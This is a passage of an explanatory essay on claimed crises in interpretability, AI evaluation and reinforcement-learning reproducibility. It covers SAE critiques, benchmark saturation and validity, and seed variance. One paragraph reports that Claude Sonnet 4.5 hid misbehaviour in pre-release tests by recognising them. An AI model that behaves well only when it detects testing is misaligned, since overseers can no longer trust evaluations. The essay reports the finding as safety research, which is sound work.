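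The team said these results alone would not have changed its plans, but other groups were finding similar things. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple baselines could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers kept getting encouraging results, but the advantage disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win".

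### Readable features in random networks

After these comparisons, SAEs might still have shown accurately what a model had learned, even if they were poor tools. Tests with random controls cast doubt on their accuracy.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomized the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the models' activations. In many cases, especially with larger models, the features got automated interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. A high score therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

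The likely reason is that a random network still passes along information about which word it received. A feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing. When the team replaced each word with fresh noise, the scores fell to about chance.

The team found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represented something more abstract. In the random models, features mostly kept responding to only one or a few words. SAEs may therefore find some of what a model has learned, even though the usual score doesn't prove it.

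Heap and colleagues note that the 2023 work that helped to popularise SAEs had included this control, and that the scores clearly separated a trained model from a random one. But that work used a model with a single layer. In larger models, the scores did not clearly separate the two.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 were active at a time, and some were common while others were very rare. Four SAE designs each captured about 71% of the variation in the data, which people would normally consider fairly good. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200. The design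 clearly matters a lot, but researchers can't tell from the reconstruction error which design has found the right features.

They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the models' behaviour.

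The experiment gives a strong reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. One version let each decoder direction move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Within that limit, a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so there was room for real learning.

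### The same weakness in other methods

Interpretability researchers had seen this kind of failure before. A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and his colleagues showed that some of these maps still looked plausible after the classifier's weights had been randomised.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, collects similar failures from almost every major family of methods. Probes, SAEs, searches for the "circuits" behind a behaviour and even causal methods can all produce convincing explanations of random networks.

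Careless statistics explain some of this, since researchers don't always correct for running many tests. The paper is mainly about a harder problem, non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, many different probes may fit the same activations. Causal methods have a different difficulty, because a network may have several independent routes to the same answer. If a researcher disables one and another takes over, she may wrongly conclude that the disabled part did nothing.

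If this argument is right, replacing SAEs with another method won't solve the field's problem. But the evidence, a survey of known failures and a small demonstration, shows only that the weakness is widespread. It doesn't show what share of published findings are wrong, so the field has no equivalent of the 36% replication rate that shocked psychologists.

The paper itself draws the comparison with psychology's replication crisis and recommends similar reforms. It recommends that researchers test each finding against a randomised network, report how uncertain the finding is, and state exactly which question about the model their explanation is meant to answer.

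### Replies to the critics

The most direct defence of SAEs is *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen replaced the kind of labels used in *AxBench* with ones made from the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature, they measured how well its activity predicted each tag, and they kept the fifty best matches that passed their other checks. With these labels, steering scores on several of the sites were about as high as the LoRA score in *AxBench*.

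The comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested features selected for a good match, whereas the earlier test sampled from a general list. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because the concepts were simpler, and it still beat the SAEs. But the grades for including the concept improved too, and SAEs almost caught up with prompting on that measure, so easier concepts probably don't explain the whole improvement.

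Jørgensen and Hansen also repeated the original test on 100 random features and got largely the same poor scores. The two papers are therefore compatible, since a typical SAE feature with its automatic label steers badly but a carefully chosen one can steer fairly well. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering with features as a form of "controlled damage" to the model, and they think it is more useful for research than for products.

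Researchers who use causal methods, such as copying activations from one sum into another, have a different defence. They usually don't know in advance which activations to copy, so Potts and his colleagues developed a method that searches for a direction in the activations that makes the copying work. But such a flexible search might also succeed on a random network.

Potts accepts that this can happen and says researchers should test the direction on new cases, such as sums they left out of the search. He says his group has compared its results with random baselines since its earliest work on the method, and that structure from random networks does not generalise in any meaningful way.

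A test of generalisation is a good answer for many experiments, but Potts admits it has limits. If researchers use every relevant example in the search, they have no new cases left to test. A 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues also shows that sufficiently powerful non-linear methods can find arbitrary structure in a network, and Potts thinks a test of generalisation would not be enough to solve that problem.

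### How researchers changed course

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs. They still expected SAEs to help with tasks like investigating mysterious behaviour in a model, but no longer believed that a little extra work would turn SAEs into a "magic bullet".

The record only partly supports Potts's view that statements like this one, rather than the earlier negative evaluations, changed opinion. Smith and colleagues listed *AxBench* among the reasons for their decision, so at least some insiders took an outside evaluation seriously. *AxBench* appeared only about two months before their statement, which makes it hard to tell whether other researchers were following influential people or responding to accumulating evidence.

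Insiders and critics also overlapped. Nanda helped write *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and the *AxBench* team thanked him for advice on choosing features. According to Potts, Anthropic also seemed to move from SAEs in March 2025 to related methods such as transcoders, which learn a sparse version of a model's computation instead of its activations.

The harshest public criticism came from outside. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), which argued that the field rested on a flawed assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

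1. Modern AI models are complex systems, in which behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak interactions.
2. People usually understand such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air.
3. A useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, but a large model's weights take up terabytes.
4. Compressing the model that far would lose the unusual cases, which are often where the danger lies.
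5. So a complete mechanistic explanation is probably out of reach.

They also listed methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed, from saliency maps to SAEs, and called the returns "roughly nonexistent".

The argument is fairly strong against the hope of explaining a whole model at once, but weaker against more modest work, since a researcher may need to understand only the part of a model that bears on one question. In the essay, Hendrycks also promotes an alternative he had helped develop, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons.

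In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team went further than it had in March, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", tests that researchers can run on current models. The team conceded that this broader work was no longer really mechanistic interpretability, but didn't think the name mattered.

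The team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, was unusually frank about its record. It said it had made significant tactical errors, had progressed much more slowly than it could have, and had learned far more from tests like the one on harmful prompts than from efforts to reduce reconstruction error.

Its main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than simple steering at this task.

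The example counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that interpretability has produced almost no returns. But it also partly supports them, because the method that worked was simple and didn't require reverse-engineering the model.

Google DeepMind's team urged other researchers to join it, and Nanda promoted the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. A commenter who appears to be Hendrycks thanked Nanda and remarked that "most people pivot quietly", but said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Another commenter worried that much of AI safety research had given up on deep understanding, and saw the new plan as a further step in that direction. A third quoted Kuhn and welcomed the plan, arguing that a field becomes paradigmatic by solving problems its members agree are important.

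Some researchers kept the original goal of full reverse-engineering. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* responded that reports of its death "have been greatly exaggerated" and pointed to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Even the Google DeepMind team disagreed internally about how much curiosity-driven research the field needed.

### The Cammarata dispute

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, published a 26,000-word post that insiders had to respond to. He argued that the field was in much better shape than people thought, because researchers had misread neural networks as tangled when most of their neurons were readable. At OpenAI, he had helped develop methods for studying single neurons, and he had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail.

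Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes one of Cammarata's examples. A neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cars and cats, so it seemed to represent unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape found in both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he also examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much more recent language model.

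If he is right about most neurons, there is less need for SAEs, since researchers developed them largely to untangle neurons that seemed to mix concepts. But one convincing reinterpretation doesn't show that he is right about other neurons. It is easy to find something two images share once you have seen them, so a good test would be to predict which new images will activate the neuron.

Many people were enthusiastic about the post, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. Potts called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally, and that the post gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers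 had taken his claims too far, and said that he and his colleagues would soon publish technical results on modern language models.

The episode suggests that the field's self-criticism isn't just a reaction to bad news. Nanda had publicly lowered his expectations a year earlier, and he would not raise them on thin evidence.

### How far the statements went

On the four-step scale, the main public statements look like this:

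| Date | Statement | Speaker | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Heap and colleagues ask for routine random controls | Insiders | Call for reform |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues deprioritise SAEs | Insiders | Change of programme |
| May 2025 | Hendrycks and Hiscott say the field rests on a flawed assumption | Outside critics with a rival approach | Crisis declaration, without the word |
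| December 2025 | *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drops full reverse-engineering | Insiders | Change of programme |
| December 2025 | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for new statistical foundations | Insiders | Call for reform |
| May 2026 | *Steering LLMs?* defends SAEs with better labels | Insiders | Correction |
| October 2026 | Potts, Hilton and Nanda dispute Cammarata's claim | Insiders | Correction |

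*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the hardest paper to classify. It describes a fundamental and serious problem, which comes close to the definition of a crisis declaration. But it accepts the field's aims and proposes a way to meet them, and it uses the word "crisis" for psychology's troubles, not interpretability's.

Insiders who say outright that interpretability is in crisis are very hard to find, and the table contains no such statement. Potts does imply that interpretability researchers declared a crisis, because he contrasts them with post-training researchers, who he says did not. Interpretability researchers mostly published their failures, asked for better controls and, in the case of one influential team, publicly abandoned a goal.

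## Evaluation: a crisis declared over what the tests measure

In evaluation, unlike in interpretability, people openly use the word "crisis". In early March 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, wrote on the social network X that "there is an evaluation crisis" and that he didn't "really know how good these models are right now". He no longer knew which scores to look at. He had tried relying on his own impressions of the models, but worried that he was testing too few prompts and seeing what he expected to see.

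### How the phrase spread

The phrase moved from social media to journalism and then into academic work. TBPN Digest's *Timeline* (2025), a podcast summary, had "AI evals in crisis" in its headline on 3 March. By June, MIT Technology Review was discussing how to fix AI's evaluation crisis. *Evalet* (2025), a research paper on evaluating language models, quotes Karpathy's post in its reference list.

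Kearns (2025) went further and titled a section of his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, "The evaluation crisis". The thesis appeared online in February 2026. Kearns writes that "some researchers" use the term, but the only one he cites is Karpathy.

Karpathy depends on benchmarks to compare models but does not specialise in evaluation, as Kearns does. Kearns helped write *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks. Bean and colleagues begin their web page summarising the review by asking whether there is "a scientific crisis in AI evaluations".

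Some specialists had used the word "crisis" earlier. A reading list by the Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan includes a 2023 paper by Anya Belz and her colleagues with "The Reproducibility Crisis in Human Evaluation in NLP" in its title. NLP is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Ruder, an NLP researcher, writes of "the current benchmark crisis" in *The evolving landscape of LLM evaluation* and blames it on tests that become too easy, models that memorise the answers, and overfitting.

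Searching for the word "crisis" would still be a poor way to measure alarm. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) says that flawed benchmarks are producing "something of a crisis of reliability", but the phrase is the staff writer's, and the researchers he quotes are milder. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) mentions a "crisis of confidence", but means the public's confidence in AI. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) conveys alarm in its title without the word.

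Karpathy's post counts as a crisis declaration because not knowing how good the models are is a fundamental and serious problem. Most specialists have instead called for reform, even when they borrowed his phrase. Karpathy is also an insider in the sense used here, because his work depends on the tests. But nearly everyone who builds or chooses AI models depends on them too, so far more people have a reason to complain about bad benchmarks than about bad sparse autoencoders.

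The complaints cover at least three failures. A test can stop distinguishing between the best models, its scores can rise for reasons unrelated to ability, and it can measure something other than the quality it is named for.

### Tests that no longer separate the best models

The first of these failures is saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are close together but well below that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation. A stagnated test can become useful again when someone invents a better kind of model.

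The team measured saturation with an index that anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard. Let s₁ be the score of the best model, s₅ the score of the fifth best (both as fractions), and n the number of questions. Then

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
S = exp(−R²)

SE is an estimate of how much the gap between the two models could vary by chance, and R compares the actual gap with SE. When the gap is small relative to SE, S is close to 1. The team called saturation high if S was at least 0.7 and very high if it was at least 0.9.

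The study found high or very high saturation in 29 of its 60 language-model benchmarks, and very high saturation in 14 of those. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated comes from this result.

That share depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual calculation would divide by n, but the team divided by the square root of n so that the largest benchmarks wouldn't look unsaturated just because of their size. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 88%. With the square root, S is about 0.82, so the test is highly saturated. With n, S is practically zero. When the team tried n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the overall ranking changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92). The study therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation more reliably than it counts the saturated ones.

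The index also can't separate saturation from stagnation. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark where five models are stuck at 30% would look as saturated as one where five models score 95%. Some of the 29 benchmarks may be too hard for current models.

About 43% of benchmarks from the past two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference could be due to chance, but age was also one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the team considered many factors together. The other was the number of questions. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger n makes SE smaller in the formula.

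Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, which surprised the team. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, far too few to show that secrecy is useless.

A saturated benchmark does little harm if people stop using it, but often they don't. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how readily models produce offensive text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but researchers were still using it widely after 2024.

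### Scores that rise without better models

Chatbot Arena was the main public ranking of language models when Karpathy wrote his post. A visitor types in a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Elo system, also used in chess. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of spending partly by this ranking.

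In April 2025, Shivalika Singh, Sara Hooker and their colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Chatbot Arena. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores creates an upward bias even if nobody cheats. If the 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only through random variation in the votes, the highest score would be, on average, about two standard errors above the true level. Some versions were probably better than others, though, so part of the winner's advantage was real.

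The site's organisers answered that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison, a software developer who follows language models closely, thought this missed the point, since a company can still submit dozens of versions and release whichever one the voters prefer. It could also learn that voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, neither of which makes a model more capable.

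Some of the critics had a stake in the dispute because they worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models. They began the study because the site seemed to be showing one of those models to voters less often than commercial rivals. But Meta had already given people a reason to distrust the ranking, because the version of Llama 4 that did so well there was not the one it released. Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote this as a warning about benchmarks that also serve as marketing.

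SWE-bench Verified had a different problem. It asks a model to fix real faults in open-source software, then runs automatic tests to check the fix. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, using tasks that people had checked by hand, so it was criticising its own work when it dropped the benchmark in 2026. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI's two main reasons were that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty tests that rejected working fixes, and that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant software a model had seen in training rather than how well it could program.

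Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, and contamination makes them look better. A model that scores 80% might solve more of the tasks if someone repaired the tests, or fewer if it hadn't seen the software before. A small improvement in the score is therefore very hard to interpret.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, agreed that SWE-bench Verified rejects correct solutions.

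Stanford researchers Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong found wrongly marked answers in other benchmarks too. They looked for questions that unusually many models got wrong, had a language model examine them, and passed the suspicious ones to people. Of the questions they flagged in nine popular benchmarks, 84% were faulty. In one case the correct answer was "$5" and the marking software rejected "5 dollars". According to Stanford HAI, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place on one benchmark after corrections. The researchers may have chosen this case because it is striking, but it shows that marking errors don't always affect every model equally.

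Researchers used to guard against contamination by writing new questions after a model was trained. This no longer works for models that can search the web during a test. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (Reiter, 2025) cites a study in which some models' scores fell by 15% when the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test data.

### Tests that do not measure what they name

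A benchmark can have fresh questions, correct answers and plenty of room for higher scores, and still have poor construct validity, meaning that it is a poor measure of what it is supposed to test. AI researchers face the same difficulty as psychologists, because they can't observe "reasoning" or "harmlessness" directly.

Bean and colleagues studied how carefully researchers establish what their benchmarks measure. They searched 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024, found 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and asked 29 experts to review them. 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

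Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 80. If the two models were equally good and made their errors independently, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Without some measure of uncertainty, a reader could easily conclude that the first model is better.

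The choice of questions can also mislead people. Bean and colleagues mention benchmarks that reuse AIME, an American school mathematics contest that doesn't allow calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle larger numbers.

The review surveyed research practice, so it doesn't show that 84% of the comparisons were wrong. A paper can omit a statistical test and still report a real difference. When two reviewers judged the same paper, they also agreed only moderately. The more basic worry is that nearly half of the papers gave no reason to believe the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

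In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues tested validity more directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and ranked the models on each of the other 48. If the benchmarks are valid, two tests of reasoning should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should agree more with each other than with rankings from tests of something else.

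Rankings on different reasoning tests correlated with each other, but they correlated about as well with rankings on knowledge tests, so a model's rank on a "reasoning" benchmark wasn't evidence about reasoning in particular. By contrast, safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models very differently, and some correlations were close to zero or negative.

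One of the clearest cases is BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just be bad at reasoning. When Desai and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on BBQ, the ranking was closer to the models' ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. This accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model, so a company could reduce the reported bias by making the model better at reasoning.

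The marking method also had a large effect on how models ranked. Benchmarks that used the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, tended to rank models similarly, and a shared format predicted this agreement better than a shared subject did.

Some of these results have a more charitable explanation. Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so valid tests of two different abilities could still produce the same ranking. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability. Kearns found that model size dominated benchmark results so strongly that standard statistical methods for identifying separate abilities mostly recovered size instead. His own method, which accounts for size first, was better at predicting scores on benchmarks he had left out.

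Disagreement between safety tests also does not prove that the tests are bad. "Bias" may cover several unrelated behaviors. If so, researchers should expect different tests of bias to disagree, but they should stop reporting any one of them as a measure of bias in general. Some benchmarks did agree with similar tests. OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, agreed much better with another test of excessive refusal than with tests of reasoning or knowledge.

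### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard it can be to interpret even a recent and careful test. It puts a model into simple, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% in the standard set-up.

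The set-up is the software that connects the model to the test. It can affect, for instance, how the model receives information about the game and what it retains from earlier moves. The standard score measures how well the model plays under the same conditions as every other model, so it is the natural choice for comparing models, though those conditions may favour one company's models over another's. The adapted score measures what the model can do with software designed for it. It is better evidence about whether AI can do the task at all, but comparing it with another model's standard score would be misleading.

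In this case, the choice of score changes which model ranks higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, which put it almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But someone who compared that 79% with OpenAI's 100% would conclude that OpenAI's model was far better.

The gap between the two set-ups also matters for safety. If changing the software can add almost thirty points, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that wording and choice of examples affect performance so much that it is hard to prove a system can't do something dangerous.

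Neither score shows what ability the games measure. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test how well a model learns something new, but an outsider can't tell from the scores how much developers had trained their models on similar games. Still, even the lower score reflects a huge rise in eight months, and the choice of software probably doesn't explain all of it.

### The case against calling it a crisis

Saturation is often a sign of success. If a test of school mathematics is valid and every leading model answers nearly every question correctly, the models have learned school mathematics, and researchers can move on to something harder. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral for this reason. It becomes a problem when the test is poor, because people may then believe that models have mastered something they haven't.

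Researchers also keep producing new tests. ARC-AGI-3 is the third in its series, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes recent benchmarks built around economically valuable work and real remote jobs. Replacing tests that are no longer useful is a reasonable response, but it helps only if the new ones are better. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* criticizes new benchmarks for often repeating the practices of old ones. It proposes that researchers publish every model's answer to every question, so that others can find faulty or leaked questions. Its authors have started a public collection, which already holds more than 10.7 million answers.

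The best evidence against declaring a crisis comes from image recognition, an older part of AI. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade trying to improve their scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and many people suspected that their programs had become good at its test set rather than at recognising objects in general. Benjamin Recht and his colleagues checked by building a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs that had done best on the old photographs still did best on the new ones, and each improvement on the old set came with a somewhat larger improvement on the new one. Recht's team concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder, and that years of reusing the same test had done little damage.

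This is a good reason not to dismiss a popular benchmark's rankings. If the same is true of language models, their exact scores may be too high but their order roughly right, and most people use the order. But the programs that Recht tested had not learned from a large part of the internet, where test questions and answers are often available. Companies also could not submit 27 private versions of a model to ImageNet and let the public choose a favourite. And the DeepSeek-R1 case shows that correcting a language benchmark can change the order a great deal.

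Recht's result also provides very little evidence about construct validity. His team made new questions of the same kind as the old ones, which is a good way to test whether models have overfitted to a particular set but can't show that this kind of question measures the wrong thing. If someone wrote a thousand new BBQ questions in the same style, the rankings might well hold, but they would still depend partly on how well each model reasons.

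The word "crisis" is therefore easier to defend for claims about particular qualities, such as reasoning or bias, than for the general claim that AI models have improved. Karpathy's complaint was in between. He could hardly have doubted that the models of 2025 were better than those of 2020, but he could no longer tell how good each one was, which is what many people consult benchmarks to find out.

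## Reinforcement learning: a reproducibility alarm and what followed

In 2017 and 2018, researchers in reinforcement learning (RL) reported that many of the field's comparisons between methods were unreliable, and some of them wrote of a "reproducibility crisis". By 2021, an influential critique treated a crisis as something that might still happen. Researchers now share far more code and have better statistical tools, but identical RL experiments still give very different results.

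### Why identical experiments disagree

A program that uses random numbers starts from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices that follow. When researchers train a network to recognise photographs, the seed affects the initial weights and the order of the photographs, but every run uses the same set. An RL agent gathers its own data by acting, so an early random choice can change the data it learns from later.

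The simulated figure earns points for walking and loses them for falling. In one run, it happens to lurch forward early and gets a reward, so it lurches more often and soon has plenty of data about moving forward. In another run of the same code, the first few lurches end in falls, so the figure learns to stand still and collects almost no data about walking. After millions of steps, the first figure may be running while the second is still standing in place.

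The agent also has to deliberately act somewhat randomly to discover better actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names other sources of variation, including small inconsistencies in how graphics chips do arithmetic. It calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

### The same algorithm, twice

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of how much the random seed can affect results. They trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a popular RL algorithm, changing only the seed. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016.

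Five runs was normal at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep RL paper the team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had the team. A researcher could therefore have published one of these groups of runs as an improvement on the other.

The experiment shows only that such a mistake is possible. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will show a larger difference than others. The team's comparison of codebases is more worrying because it doesn't depend on a particular split. Three published versions of TRPO, run with the same settings on HalfCheetah, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205. The versions differed in details that papers often left out. A researcher who happened to use the third version as a baseline could have made a mediocre new method look like a breakthrough.

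### How picking the best run inflates a score

Henderson and colleagues also noted that some papers reported only the best few of their runs. This creates the same upward bias as picking the best of many private versions for Chatbot Arena. Suppose five runs of an algorithm score 740, 880, 1,000, 1,090 and 1,290. The average is 1,000. A team that compares its best run with another team's average will report a 29% improvement even if both teams used the same algorithm.

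If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is roughly

- μ + 0.85σ for three runs
- μ + 1.16σ for five runs
- μ + 1.54σ for ten runs

Extra runs make an average more accurate, but they increase the bias from reporting only the best run. Even averaging the best five of ten runs inflates the expected score by about 0.74 standard deviations, or nearly 150 points if the standard deviation across runs is 200.

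A researcher may drop a run simply because it seems to have broken. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to good practice, lists discarding or replacing runs as a common error. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers could select seeds in a biased way without realising it. Selecting seeds this way is much like testing five outcomes in a psychology experiment and reporting only the one that came out significant.

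### A baseline without a neural network

Some of the standard tasks also turned out not to need deep RL. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) tried a simple method that used no neural network. Recht later led the rebuilding of ImageNet's test set.

In their method, a table of numbers M converts what the agent senses, x, directly into its movements, Mx. The program makes a small random change δ to the table, tries the agent with the change added and with it subtracted, and moves M towards whichever did better. It does this for many random changes at once:

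M ← M + (α / bσ) Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

Here r₊ and r₋ are the rewards from the two trials, b is the number of changes the program keeps (the most promising ones), σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and α sets the step size.

The team tested this on six simulated walking, running and swimming tasks common in RL research. On the hardest task, which involves a humanoid figure, the method reached an average reward of over 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. It needed at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method. Deep RL algorithms did better on some tasks. On a two-legged walking task, the method scored 894 after a million steps, while PPO scored about 3,500, and on HalfCheetah another deep RL algorithm scored more than twice as much as the method.

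Because the method took so little computation, Mania and colleagues could run it with 100 seeds. Though the method was simple, its results still depended on the seed. It succeeded about 70% of the time on most of the tasks but only 20% of the time on the two-legged walker. With some seeds the humanoid learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards.

They also found a problem with what the humanoid task measured. The humanoid earned five points for every step on which it stayed upright, so it could get nearly 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps. One earlier study had set its target score at 2,500. Henderson and colleagues had found a similar problem in a swimming task, where an agent could score about 130 by curling up and flailing.

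This setback resembles the one in interpretability when prompting beat sparse autoencoders. It weakened the claim that progress on these tasks required sophisticated algorithms, but did much less to weaken the claim that deep RL works on harder problems like Go, where nobody had shown that a table of numbers would be enough.

### The details that explained an advantage

PPO, which OpenAI introduced in 2017 as a refinement of TRPO, later became important in training language models. Both algorithms try to stop the agent from changing its behaviour too much in one update. PPO does this by maximising the average of

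min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A is an estimate of how much better than usual the action was. The clip function holds ρ within ε of 1, so the agent gains nothing from making a good action much more likely all at once. Researchers widely believed that clipping was why PPO did better than TRPO.

But the standard PPO code also contained nine other changes, such as rescaling the rewards, that the PPO paper hardly mentioned or left out. The TRPO code that researchers compared it with didn't have them. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested both algorithms with and without such changes, training at least 80 agents for each average.

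| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the changes | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the changes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the changes | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, the changes added 371 points to PPO's score and 423 to TRPO's, while switching between the algorithms changed the score by at most 99. On Humanoid, TRPO with the changes beat PPO. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the changes accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

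PPO with all its implementation details outperformed TRPO as people normally ran it, so PPO was a sensible choice for anyone who only wanted a good tool. But people were wrong about why it worked, which matters more to researchers who hope to build a better algorithm on the same idea.

### Conclusions from a handful of runs

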